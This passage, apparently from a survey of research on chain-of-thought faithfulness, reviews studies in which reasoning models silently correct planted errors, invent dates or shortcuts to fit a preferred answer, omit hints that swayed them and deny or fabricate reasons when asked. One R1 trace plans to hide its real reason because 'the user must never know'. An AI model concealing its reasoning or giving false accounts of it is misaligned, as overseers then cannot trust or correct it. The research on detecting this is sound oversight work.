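Reasoning models can recover very well from inserted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each begin a solution, used another model to add a mistake, and let the original model finish. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training, both normally scored 96.4% on GSM8K. With the inserted mistakes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.3% and Llama 43.1%. The researchers saw both open and silent corrections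 but did not count them separately, so the study replicates the recovery but not the proportion of corrections that were silent. They also caution that a mistake from another model may be unusually easy to spot.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, come closer to measuring silent error correction. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They began each trace with a step containing false arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and had the model continue from there. They compared the trace's conclusion with the model's final answer. In one GSM8K problem, the trace's conclusion was $20, but the final answer was $18, which is correct.

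| Inserted errors | Trace wrong, answer right | Corrected in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-trained models, GSM8K | 55–78% | Under 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 20.1% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 10.8% | 81.9% |

So reasoning training alone does not determine whether a model corrects itself openly. The R1-trained models nearly always left the mistake uncorrected in the trace, while Qwen3-4B usually addressed it there.

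The pattern also appeared on new problems that Phan and colleagues wrote for the purpose, which counts against the explanation that the models had memorised the answers. It persisted when they hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty trace to work from, and when they made the answer start with "Based on my thinking above". This makes it unlikely that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem afresh when answering. They could still have redone the sum from the correct numbers in the trace, and a reader who sees a worked solution after the trace should check whether it explicitly shows the corrected step.

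Phan and colleagues also have evidence on whether silent recovery and open error-finding share a mechanism. They took the average difference in internal state between runs with a hidden recovery and ordinary runs, then added it to the model's state as it worked. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting the difference cut accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models about 5 points better at pointing out the wrong step in written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Because an adjustment derived from silent recoveries also improved open error-finding, the results fit a shared ability to notice errors, plus a separate tendency to mention them or not, better than they fit two unrelated modes of reasoning.

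However, all of these errors were planted. When the same four models wrote their traces without planted errors, a wrong trace led to a right answer on at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems and 0.4% of the competition problems.

### Silent corrections that nobody planted

The most thorough search for silent corrections in ordinary traces found very few. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined solutions from five models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge model checked each correct solution for mistakes that a later step or the answer corrected without comment.

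| Problem set | Correct solutions flagged, range over five models |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0–0.12% |
| MATH, high-school competition problems | 0.44–2.07% |
| MMLU, maths and physics questions | 0.22–2.14% |

Arcuschin and colleagues report no evidence of silent corrections beyond likely dataset contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the problems and answers in training. An early version of the paper listed silent corrections as one of three kinds of unfaithfulness, but the current version moves them to an appendix with "Negative Results" in its title.

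Barez and colleagues later overstate the paper's findings, writing that it "documented" cases of silent correction and that such errors "appear frequently" in multi-step maths problems. The flag rates were about 2% or less, and the researchers declined to treat the flagged cases as evidence. The paper does print a few cases. In one, GPT-4o defines the number of bananas in a basket as y = 2 × y, which is impossible unless y is zero, then two steps later writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 and gets the right answer.

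Some of the flags are also wrong. In one printed example, a problem gives the price of a banana as the difference between the prices of an orange and a pear. DeepSeek V3 gets −60, writes that a price can't be negative, and continues with 60. The judge flagged this as an error, but 60 is the sensible reading and the change is explained in the response. The judge also flagged Llama 3.3 70B for writing that someone must stand at least 1 foot beyond a dragon's 1,000-foot flames to be safe, which is hardly a mistake. The judge probably missed some real cases too, and the researchers regard their count as a lower bound.

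The contamination explanation is not well supported either. The evidence is that two other models, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could recall details of old problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition, but none of the three sets in the table consists of Putnam problems. Contamination also wouldn't make these traces faithful. If a model writes 16 and then uses a memorized 13, the trace still contains an unacknowledged correction. Contamination only weakens the idea that the model found and fixed the error through reasoning it didn't write down.

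Li and colleagues put silent corrections at 5.2% of the mismatched steps in their study. That figure does not contradict these low rates, because it covers only steps already picked out as suspect. For an ordinary trace, a writing slip deserves at least as much consideration as a hidden repair as an explanation.

### Contradictory answers with reasons to match

The main finding of Arcuschin and colleagues concerns a different mixed case. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", in separate conversations, with ten responses to each. Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

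1. The share of correct responses differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
2. Over all the questions on the same property, such as the length of books, the model leaned at least 5 points towards yes or towards no.
3. The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

The last two conditions are meant to distinguish a systematic preference from ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, had to compare the release dates of two films, including *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered yes in all 25 responses to one version of the question and in 23 of 25 responses to the reverse, changing the date it gave for *Puratchikkaaran* to fit its answer. Further checks showed that it did not know the film's date. In other cases, models kept the facts the same but changed the standard of comparison. For example, they used the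 area of a city proper to argue that the city was smaller and a wider area to argue that it was larger.

In the first version of the study, with 7,400 pairs, the rates for the leading models ranged from about 3% to nearly 20%. Arcuschin and colleagues later rebuilt the question set, requiring two sources for each fact and a minimum gap between the values, and removing ambiguous questions. The new rates ranged from 0.04% to 13.5%, with GPT-4o-mini the highest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 19.6% to 6.5%. The question sets differ in several ways, but ambiguity probably accounts for a good part of the drop. Two annotators who checked samples of the new questions still found 1.5% to 2% of them ambiguous, which might fully explain the rates of models below 2% but can't explain GPT-4o-mini's.

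More reasoning did not always help. In the first version, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose when the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). With the lower limit, the model often declined to answer because it lacked the information, but with the higher one it wrote a longer trace and made up reasons for answering yes or no.

The invented dates are less clearly misrepresentations. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then decide the answer. In that case, the date would be wrong but still the real reason for the answer. They prefer the explanation that the model leans towards an answer first and then finds facts to support it. Their best evidence is that a classifier applied to the model's internal state could partly predict the lean before the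 trace began. This is suggestive, but an early lean could also affect the answer by changing which date the model recalls.

On either account, the traces omit the fact that the order of the films changed the answer. To find out whether the stated date is also a false reason, an evaluator could put the correct date in the prompt. If the model then answers both questions correctly, the date it had recalled probably determined its original answer. If it keeps answering yes and gives another argument, the date was only a justification.

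### Leaps in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for "unfaithful shortcuts", where a model uses clearly illogical reasoning to reach an answer and doesn't acknowledge it. They used 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. A judge model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step of the correct solutions, and a researcher reviewed every solution it flagged. In one trace, a model has to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tests one case, generalizes from it without justification, and concludes that only n = 1 works.

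| Developer | Without reasoning training or mode | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 72B, QwQ 32B) | 8.7% | 2.4% |

The rates are lower for all three reasoning models, but they are based on few cases. R1's 1.2%, for instance, is 2 of 172 correct solutions.

Whether a logical leap makes a trace unfaithful depends on how the model reached its conclusion. If the model already knew the answer and wrote an argument to fit it, the trace omits the recall and presents an empty argument as the source of the answer. If the model saw a pattern and guessed, the trace may accurately record bad mathematics, and the only false claim in it is that the result has been proved.

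Memorization can't fully explain these shortcuts, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took them on problems from the December 2024 exam, which was set after its training data ended. The judge flagged 17 of its solutions to that exam, and the researchers confirmed 14. When the researchers generated 26 new solutions to problems where the model had taken a shortcut before, 17 contained one again, but only 5 of those 17 reached the correct answer. If the model had known the answers and was only writing justifications for them, it should have been right more often, so many of these shortcuts look like guesses.

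The model can often identify the leap afterwards. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode marked 17 of its own 21 confirmed shortcut steps as clearly illogical, compared with 88 of about 1,240 other steps. This does not show that it detected the problem while writing. If it did, calling the result proved was a misrepresentation as well as a mathematical error.

A remembered answer with a full proof attached raises the same problem, but with no visible gap in the reasoning. An evaluator can change the question slightly, so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, and see whether the model still gives it. Even if it does, the proof may have influenced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that writing out related working makes a model more likely to recall a memorised answer. The proof would then have helped the model remember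 the answer, although it is presented as deriving it.

### When to report both failures

An evaluator should report a trace as both an omission and a misrepresentation only with separate evidence for each.

| Case | Evidence of omission | Evidence of misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 becomes 13 | The model really calculated 16 and later replaced it | The answer did not use the 16 |
| Remembered answer with a proof | The model repeats the answer after a change that makes it wrong | Corrupting the proof leaves the answer unchanged |
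| Unflagged leap | Something unstated, such as a remembered answer, carried the model over the gap | The trace presents a guess as proved |
| Preference with bent facts | Reversing the question changes which film the model puts first | Supplying the true fact leaves the preference in place |

An evaluator with evidence for only one of the two failures should report that one and list the other as untested. In the triangle trace, the misrepresentation is easier to establish, since 5 + 12 + 16 is not 30. The omission needs a test, because a slip in writing would leave the same text. In the film question, the reversed pair establishes the omission, but the evaluator can only suspect that the date is invented until someone supplies the real one. In a tally over many traces, a case with evidence for both failures belongs under both headings but counts as one faulty trace.

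## Asking the model what influenced its answer

When a trace doesn't mention a hint, the model may have left it out to keep the text short or to hide it. Asking directly about the hint helps distinguish between these explanations. If tests have already shown that the hint changed the answer, a clear reply either discloses the influence or is false, though the model can still avoid answering.

When a model is asked what influenced its answer, its reply is a self-report, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers. Evaluators need to distinguish this reply from the reasoning trace and from the final answer, which often includes a short justification. A model can state an influence in its trace, leave it out of the answer and deny it when asked. If the software deletes the trace before the follow-up question, the model has only its answer to work from, which can affect its reply.

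### What the answer leaves out of the trace

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) paired traces with answers in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models chose the wrong option that a hint pointed to.

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent". A trace of several thousand words is much more likely than a short answer to contain one of these by chance, so the true gap is probably smaller.

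Most of the trace-only cases from the models with the highest rates ended in just a letter, which omits the reason for the answer but doesn't misstate it. A few answers were worse. On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical argument for option B, but the hint pointed to D. Its answer then defended D by arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. That argument doesn't appear in the trace. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash credited "the provided answer key" without mentioning that the key came from unauthorised access.

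Young distinguishes filtering, where the model deliberately leaves out the hint, from reformulating, where it writes a tidy answer that happens not to describe how it got there. As direct evidence of planned suppression, Young quotes a GPT-OSS-120B trace containing a plan not to call D false "to avoid confusion". However, the plan was to omit the model's own doubt about D, not the hint, and the stated reason was clarity.

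### What models say when asked

Small models almost never name a hint when asked why they chose an answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Each model then had to continue the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In cases where the models had followed the expert, Qwen3-1.7B credited the expert in 1.8% of its explanations, Llama-3.2-3B in 0.5%, and Qwen3-8B in 3.1%. Eftekharizadeh cut each explanation off after 48 tokens, so these rates exclude any mention of the expert that would have come later.

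A model asked an open "why" question can still choose which reasons to give. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. The models had mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials before being asked. When asked, they said they had noticed it in 99.4%, and Mehta concludes that they had left it out deliberately.

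A model's acknowledgment of a hint in response to a follow-up question doesn't show that the hint influenced its answer. The hint is still in the conversation, so the model may first notice it then. A model can also notice a hint without using it. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explains what GDP stands for and, when asked, says it saw a tag marking a wrong answer as verified but ignored it.

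It would be useful to know how often models deny an influence that changed their answer but that they did not mention. Mehta lists 382 trials in which a model followed the hint silently. When asked, the model denied the hint in 317 of these trials and admitted it in 65. But silent cases could occur only in the two conditions that did not instruct the model to report hints, and by the paper's own percentages, only about 33 trials in those conditions lacked a confirmation, far fewer than the 317 reported denials. The 317 may count trials in which the model denied that the hint influenced it, rather than trials in which it denied noticing the hint. These numbers don't give a usable denial rate as they stand.

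Models can also report hints that were not there. When a prompt told them to look for hints before answering, they reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. A "yes" to a leading question is therefore weak evidence until the evaluator has asked the same question after prompts without a hint. Asking in advance also changes the behaviour being tested, since the instruction raised the share of wrong hints that models followed from 29.5% to 53.2%.

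Fluent self-criticism isn't reliable evidence of self-knowledge either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models explained their answers to a question about an author's age after learning the right answer. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts in fresh sessions.

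### Reasons inserted into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the trace itself, where the model could read it. They gave three open reasoning models 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence near the start of the trace that told the model to leave that item out.

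Each hint contained a reason for not mentioning Einstein. The reason was hatred of humans in an extreme hint and something milder in a plausible one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The model was then asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. Its reply counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
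|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the expected item, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the expected item, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme hint | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible hint | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, so the self-reports are easy to check. The models often cited criteria such as a wish to cover several fields instead of the inserted text. In one reply, a model said that Einstein had done most of his work before the 20th century, which is false and irrelevant. Not every failure to disclose was a fabrication, because some replies were only evasive, for example that there are many great scientists to choose from.

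The disclosure rates may also be too low. According to one passage in the paper, the follow-up question went only to responses that had dropped the expected item; according to another, it went to all 30,000. If it went to all of them, R1 often had to explain the absence of an item that was on its list. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, R1's rate for plausible hints, among the lists that lacked the item, would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63%. The same correction changes little for extreme hints, where the highest rate would be about 19%.

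### Whether the models were concealing the reason

Hao and colleagues interpret the results as concealment, and two of R1's traces support this reading. In one, written after the follow-up question, R1 writes that it excluded Einstein out of resentment towards humanity and that it can't reveal this. It then works out an academic-sounding justification and adds that "the user must never know". But much of this came from the researchers, whose system prompt told R1 that its thinking was private and whose inserted text called the exclusion "my own decision". Two traces are also too few to show how often a model reasons like this.

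All three models disclosed the plausible reason far more often than the hateful one when each was given as a hint, so they could sometimes report a reason that was in the trace. They may have hidden the hateful reason because it would look bad, or they may have been less likely to treat it as their own.

There is some evidence that models check where their words came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude Opus 4.1 to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it processed the earlier text, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for thinking of it. So the model was consulting some record of what it had been about to say. An inserted hint has no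 such record, so a model that checks this way would be right to deny that the hint was its own.

It is less clear that reasoning models do this with their traces. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. When asked, the model identified about 35% of the altered texts as not its own and did not flag any unaltered ones. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, which are closer to the ones Hao and colleagues used. These models detected changes only slightly more often than chance when a prompt had warned them, and no more often than chance when it had not.

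This makes it less likely that the models were simply disowning the hint, but doesn't rule it out. Once Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted a step, the models could locate an irrelevant one in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. A sudden declaration of hatred for humans should be at least as easy to spot. A model that disowns the text might also be scored as not disclosing it, even if it honestly replies "My notes contain an instruction that I didn't write", because that reply doesn't present the reason as the model's own.

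Disowning the hint still wouldn't justify the reasons the models gave instead, since they could have said they didn't know. R1 also gave an accurate account in a case study where the same kind of hint was in the user's message instead. It said it had left out Abraham Lincoln because the user told it to.

The internal evidence for concealment is weak. Hao and colleagues measured how closely Qwen3-8B's internal states during its explanations matched patterns of activity that tend to separate examples of a trait from examples without it. The highest correlations across the lists were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty, the lowest of the three traits tested. The researchers also report no comparison with honest explanations, so any polite reply to a puzzled user might produce similar numbers.

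A direction can also appear to matter when it doesn't. In one model that Eftekharizadeh tested, editing a direction that tracked the expert's suggestion affected the explanation, but directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A claim about a "dishonesty" direction needs this kind of control, and even then the direction might represent dishonesty as a topic rather than an intention to deceive.

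### Whether "lie" is the right word

Anthropic's hint tests found that models seldom mentioned the hints. William Walden's January 2026 paper, *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, extends those tests by asking models to reflect on unusual content in the prompt. It treats lying as worse than omitting. Although it is hard to say when a denial is a lie, that ranking is reasonable, since a reader who notices an omission may ask about it, whereas a reader who gets a denial will probably stop looking.

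*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which deception is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. A wrong self-report alone doesn't show that the model knew the report was false or meant to mislead. Shi and colleagues' definition doesn't require an aim, so it suits someone who only needs to know whether to believe the explanation.

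The content of the denial also matters. *Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone from those that depend on what the model believes. In the invented school roof case, suppose the council asks whether the head teacher's wish affected the choice of firm. "The file doesn't mention the head teacher" is false, because the file is in the prompt. "I saw the comment, but it played no part" is also false, but the evaluator learned this by deleting the comment and running the model again. The model has not run that test and may have no other way to find out.

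People also often misreport what influenced them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with brain lesions who confabulate, meaning they give false reasons for their behaviour and sincerely believe them. It cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people routinely do this too.

Models can confabulate about something as simple as the request they received. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone, while adding the internal pattern for another, such as a quark. When told to quote the request, the models named the added topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Even when a warning named the true topic, the models wrote a haiku about that topic alone in fewer than 5% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter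 model invented a story about the user in 29% of its warned traces, for instance that the user had made a mistake and then corrected it. The models were not hiding the edit, because they could not have learned of it from the text, so a statement need not be a lie even when the prompt plainly contradicts it.

The word "lie" is most justified when the model writes down the true reason first. In R1's trace about Einstein, the model states the reason, decides not to give it, and gives another. We would not call this confabulation in a person. Models also have some access to their internal states. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named a pattern that Lindsey had added to its processing in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that training can help self-explanations track changes in a model's behaviour. But Lindsey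 calls this introspective ability highly unreliable, so for most false self-reports, "denial" or "fabricated explanation" is the better term, because it describes the text without assuming a motive.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why a model's later explanation can't be taken as a record of an earlier reason. Someone can ask a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", with no randomness in its output, and then ask for the number in many separate runs, now with randomness. The replies can differ even though the model was in exactly the same state before each question, so it can't have chosen a different number in each run. A model may likewise form the reason it states only when someone asks for it.

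Shkolnikov also proposes a test for deceit, which compares how strongly a model favours two false statements. One is denying an illegal trade it made, which can protect its gains, and the other is confessing to a trade when it made none, which gains it nothing. A model that favours both equally is merely unreliable, but if it favours mainly the profitable one, the benefit of misleading someone probably contributes. In experiments on two families of open models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism it suggested. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading reply.

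The same approach can be applied to self-reports about an answer.

| What the evaluator does | Result that suggests confabulation | Result that suggests deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the reason in several separate copies of the conversation | The reasons vary, and the true one appears in neither the traces nor the replies | The traces keep stating the true reason and the replies avoid it |
| Makes the true reason more or less embarrassing | False reports stay about equally common | False reports increase with the embarrassment |
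| Changes whether the person asking has seen the trace | Little changes | The model discloses more to someone who has seen it |

*BELLS-O* (2026) tried something close to the first test. A model explained one earlier decision in seven separate branches of the conversation, and the explanations did not converge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw all seven and had to pick the most honest, it chose the one that admitted uncertainty. Varying explanations do not rule out deceit, though, since a model hiding a reason could also make up a new story each time. In the third test, mentioning the trace may lead the model to read it again, so the evaluator should leave the trace in the conversation in both versions and change only the statement about who has seen it.

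## Which failure is easier to detect

Misrepresentation seems easier to detect than omission, because a tester can check each sentence in the trace. To find an omission, she has to guess what influenced the answer without appearing in the trace, and the candidates include everything in the prompt and everything the model learned in training. Even after she has checked every sentence, no number of tests will show that the trace left nothing out.

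Whichever failure is easier to find, an omission is easier to prove than a false reason. To prove an omission, the tester has to show that a factor changed the answer and that the trace doesn't cite it. To prove that a stated reason is false, the tester has to show that the cited factor made no difference to the answer, which takes far more evidence.

In the invented school roof case, suppose the tester runs the model ten times on the original file and gets firm B every time. She then deletes the head teacher's line, runs it ten more times and gets firm A every time. If the line made no difference, a split this complete would occur about once in 185,000 attempts, so she has strong evidence that the line affects the choice. Next she moves firm B's office to the next county, and the model still picks firm B in all ten runs. If the move made the model switch with probability p, the chance of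 seeing no switch in ten runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 26%. The distance could therefore still change a quarter of the model's choices. She would need 59 runs without a switch to lower the limit on p from 26% to below 5%. Even then, the distance might be a real reason for the original choice, because the longer guarantee could be enough on its own to make the model pick firm B after the move.

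A denial is the easiest failure to test because it names the factor to change. If a reasoning trace says "The head teacher's wishes played no part", a tester can change those wishes, and a clear change in the answer proves the sentence false.

### What each kind of access should reveal

Many people who judge a trace can see only its text, and users of the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google see only a summary. Others can rerun the model with changed inputs, and a few can examine its internals. Barez and colleagues list ways to detect each of the three failure modes they describe.

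| Failure mode | Access needed, according to Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Silent error correction | The text alone, because the steps contradict each other |
| Bias-driven rationalisation | Changed inputs, such as an added hint or reordered options |
| Latent shortcuts | Model internals only, because the trace can be coherent throughout |

This seems to support the view that omissions are harder to detect than misrepresentations. Latent shortcuts, the only mode they treat as purely a failure of completeness, require the most access to detect, while the mode that a reader can catch contains a false step.

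Two of the entries are overstated, though. A reader can see that a hypotenuse of 16 becomes 13, but not whether the model corrected an error or merely wrote the wrong number. "Internals only" is too pessimistic for a memorised answer, which a small change to the question can expose. The label fits the sum 36 + 59 better. Carrying the 1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two parallel routes both give 95, so a correct answer can't show which method the model used.

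Testers who can change the inputs can reduce the guesswork about which factor to look for by planting one themselves, as Anthropic did in its hint tests, or by having another model propose candidates, as in the automated search for biases in loan and job applications. Neither method covers a factor that no person or model thought of.

### What people notice in the text

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested what readers notice when text is all they have to judge. They took 400 moral scenarios, each an image with a short description, from a benchmark that labels every scenario acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning about the scenarios, and a second model and two annotators checked it for errors. The researchers left some of these chains clean and planted one type of error in each of the others:

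- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Each of 800 participants saw one chain and its verdict, which matched the benchmark's label in half the cases. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

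| Chain | Reported an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the clean chains. Planted omissions raised that rate by 24 percentage points, contradictions by 54, and hallucinations by 51. Participants also reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong by the benchmark's standard, even in chains that had no errors, so some apparent detections were probably disagreements with the verdict. But omissions were the hardest to notice whichever verdict participants saw.

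Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Some chains used hedges such as "might" and "seems", others used phrases such as "without doubt", and the rest kept neutral wording. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. The effect was strongest for omissions. These averages seem to include the clean chains, since the three error types alone average about 58%. A confident tone makes people less likely to report an error, but part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

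### A gap in the argument and a missing cause

The omissions in this experiment are missing steps in an argument, not missing causes of a verdict. Park and colleagues set the verdicts and edited the reasoning themselves, and they did not test what had led any model to a verdict. A chain they call "clean" has no missing steps, but it could still leave out every real cause of a model's verdict.

A reader can sometimes notice a gap because the steps on either side of it don't fully connect. After reading "Firm B has the longer guarantee, so the council will save £2,000", a reader may ask where the £2,000 came from. But "Firm B has the longer guarantee, which counts in its favour" is a complete argument, and nothing in it points to the head teacher. If people notice only 39% of gaps, they would very likely notice a smaller share of missing causes.

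The result for hallucinations doesn't carry over to false reasons either. Participants could check an invented detail against the image, but a false attribution may contain only true facts, as the one about firm B's office does. The experiment shows that people spot false or conflicting statements about the world more easily than missing steps, but not that they spot misrepresentation more easily than omission.

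Some gaps are not faults. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have found a deleted step too obvious to need stating, in which case those readers were right not to report it.

### Model judges miss gaps too

Six vision-language models judged the same kinds of chains. They caught 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the hallucinations, but only 30–68% of the omissions. Repeating the check didn't help much. In five runs on a smaller set, the judge identified contradictions in every run and omissions in 28.4% of runs, and it missed 58% of the omissions all five times.

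The prompt's wording made a large difference. A generic prompt caught 31% of omissions and one that explained the error types caught 79%, both with false alarms on 20% of clean traces. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but also flagged half of the clean traces. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces have an omission and the rest are clean. The prompt that explains the error types would correctly flag 79 traces and wrongly flag 180, so about 31% of its flags would be right. The omission prompt would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 450, so only about 17% of its flags would be right.

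Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found a similar weakness in text-only judges of school-level maths. Four open models judged whether the answers in worked solutions followed. Some solutions lacked a required step and others contained an invented fact. The models passed 78–99% of the solutions with a missing step. The three smaller models were no better at catching invented facts. Only the largest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, caught them more often, flagging 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of the intact ones. Madiraju points out that a judge can reasonably pass a solution if the missing step is easy to fill in, so these rates don't show that the models would accept bad reasoning.

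The pattern reversed when a model had to continue the reasoning instead of judging it. Madiraju deleted or corrupted one number in a chain and had a small Gemma model finish the problem. When the change came late in the chain, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% of the time after a corruption. It flagged corrupted numbers in 34% of cases. The model has to recompute a missing number, but it can keep calculating with a wrong one. The test covered only one small model, but it shows how a false step can go unnoticed when it fits the steps that follow.

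### Detectors that mostly find wrong answers

Researchers can use the expert labels in Shen and colleagues' FaithCoT-Bench to test detectors on unedited traces. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used those labels to compare several detectors, separately for right and wrong answers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

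| Detector | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Effect of removing each step | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the trace | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

A wrong answer alone predicted an unfaithful trace at least as well as every automatic metric tested, because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. (The share depends on the version of the data, and is 52% by the counts in Shen and colleagues' own paper.) A metric can therefore look useful while mostly detecting wrong answers. Among traces with wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance at separating honest mistakes from unfaithful traces, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest ability. The model judge did better, but it too was weakest on these traces.

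The step-removal result bears directly on the claim that a stated step is easy to check. For a trace of T steps, the score is

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer given the full trace) − P(answer given the trace without step i)|

Among right answers, faithful traces averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405, even though a high score means that the answer depends on the steps and so ought to indicate a faithful trace. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem easily restores a deleted step, so deletion has little effect, whereas a model justifying an answer it couldn't derive depends more on the text. If they are right, redundancy makes faithful traces score lower than unfaithful ones.

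The labels come from people reading the text, so the readers, rather than the metric, might be wrong. Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second set of traces with a hint test. They took questions that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the traces where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The score was reversed again, at 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen-2.5-7B. This result counts less against the metric than it seems to, because they chose these traces for leaving out a hint, and the steps in such a trace can still affect the answer.

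In one case from this set, Llama-3.1-8B first answered E to an algebra question, then, after a hint towards B, wrote a tidy derivation of B that didn't mention the hint. Angdembay and colleagues describe the derivation as indistinguishable from genuine reasoning, and it may be genuine. When they asked the questions in this set once more without a hint, the model got 59% of them right. In many cases, then, it may have solved the problem on the hinted attempt without using the hint, which would leave no influence to disclose. Repeated runs with and without the hint could settle this, but a single trace can't.

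### A calculation worked backwards

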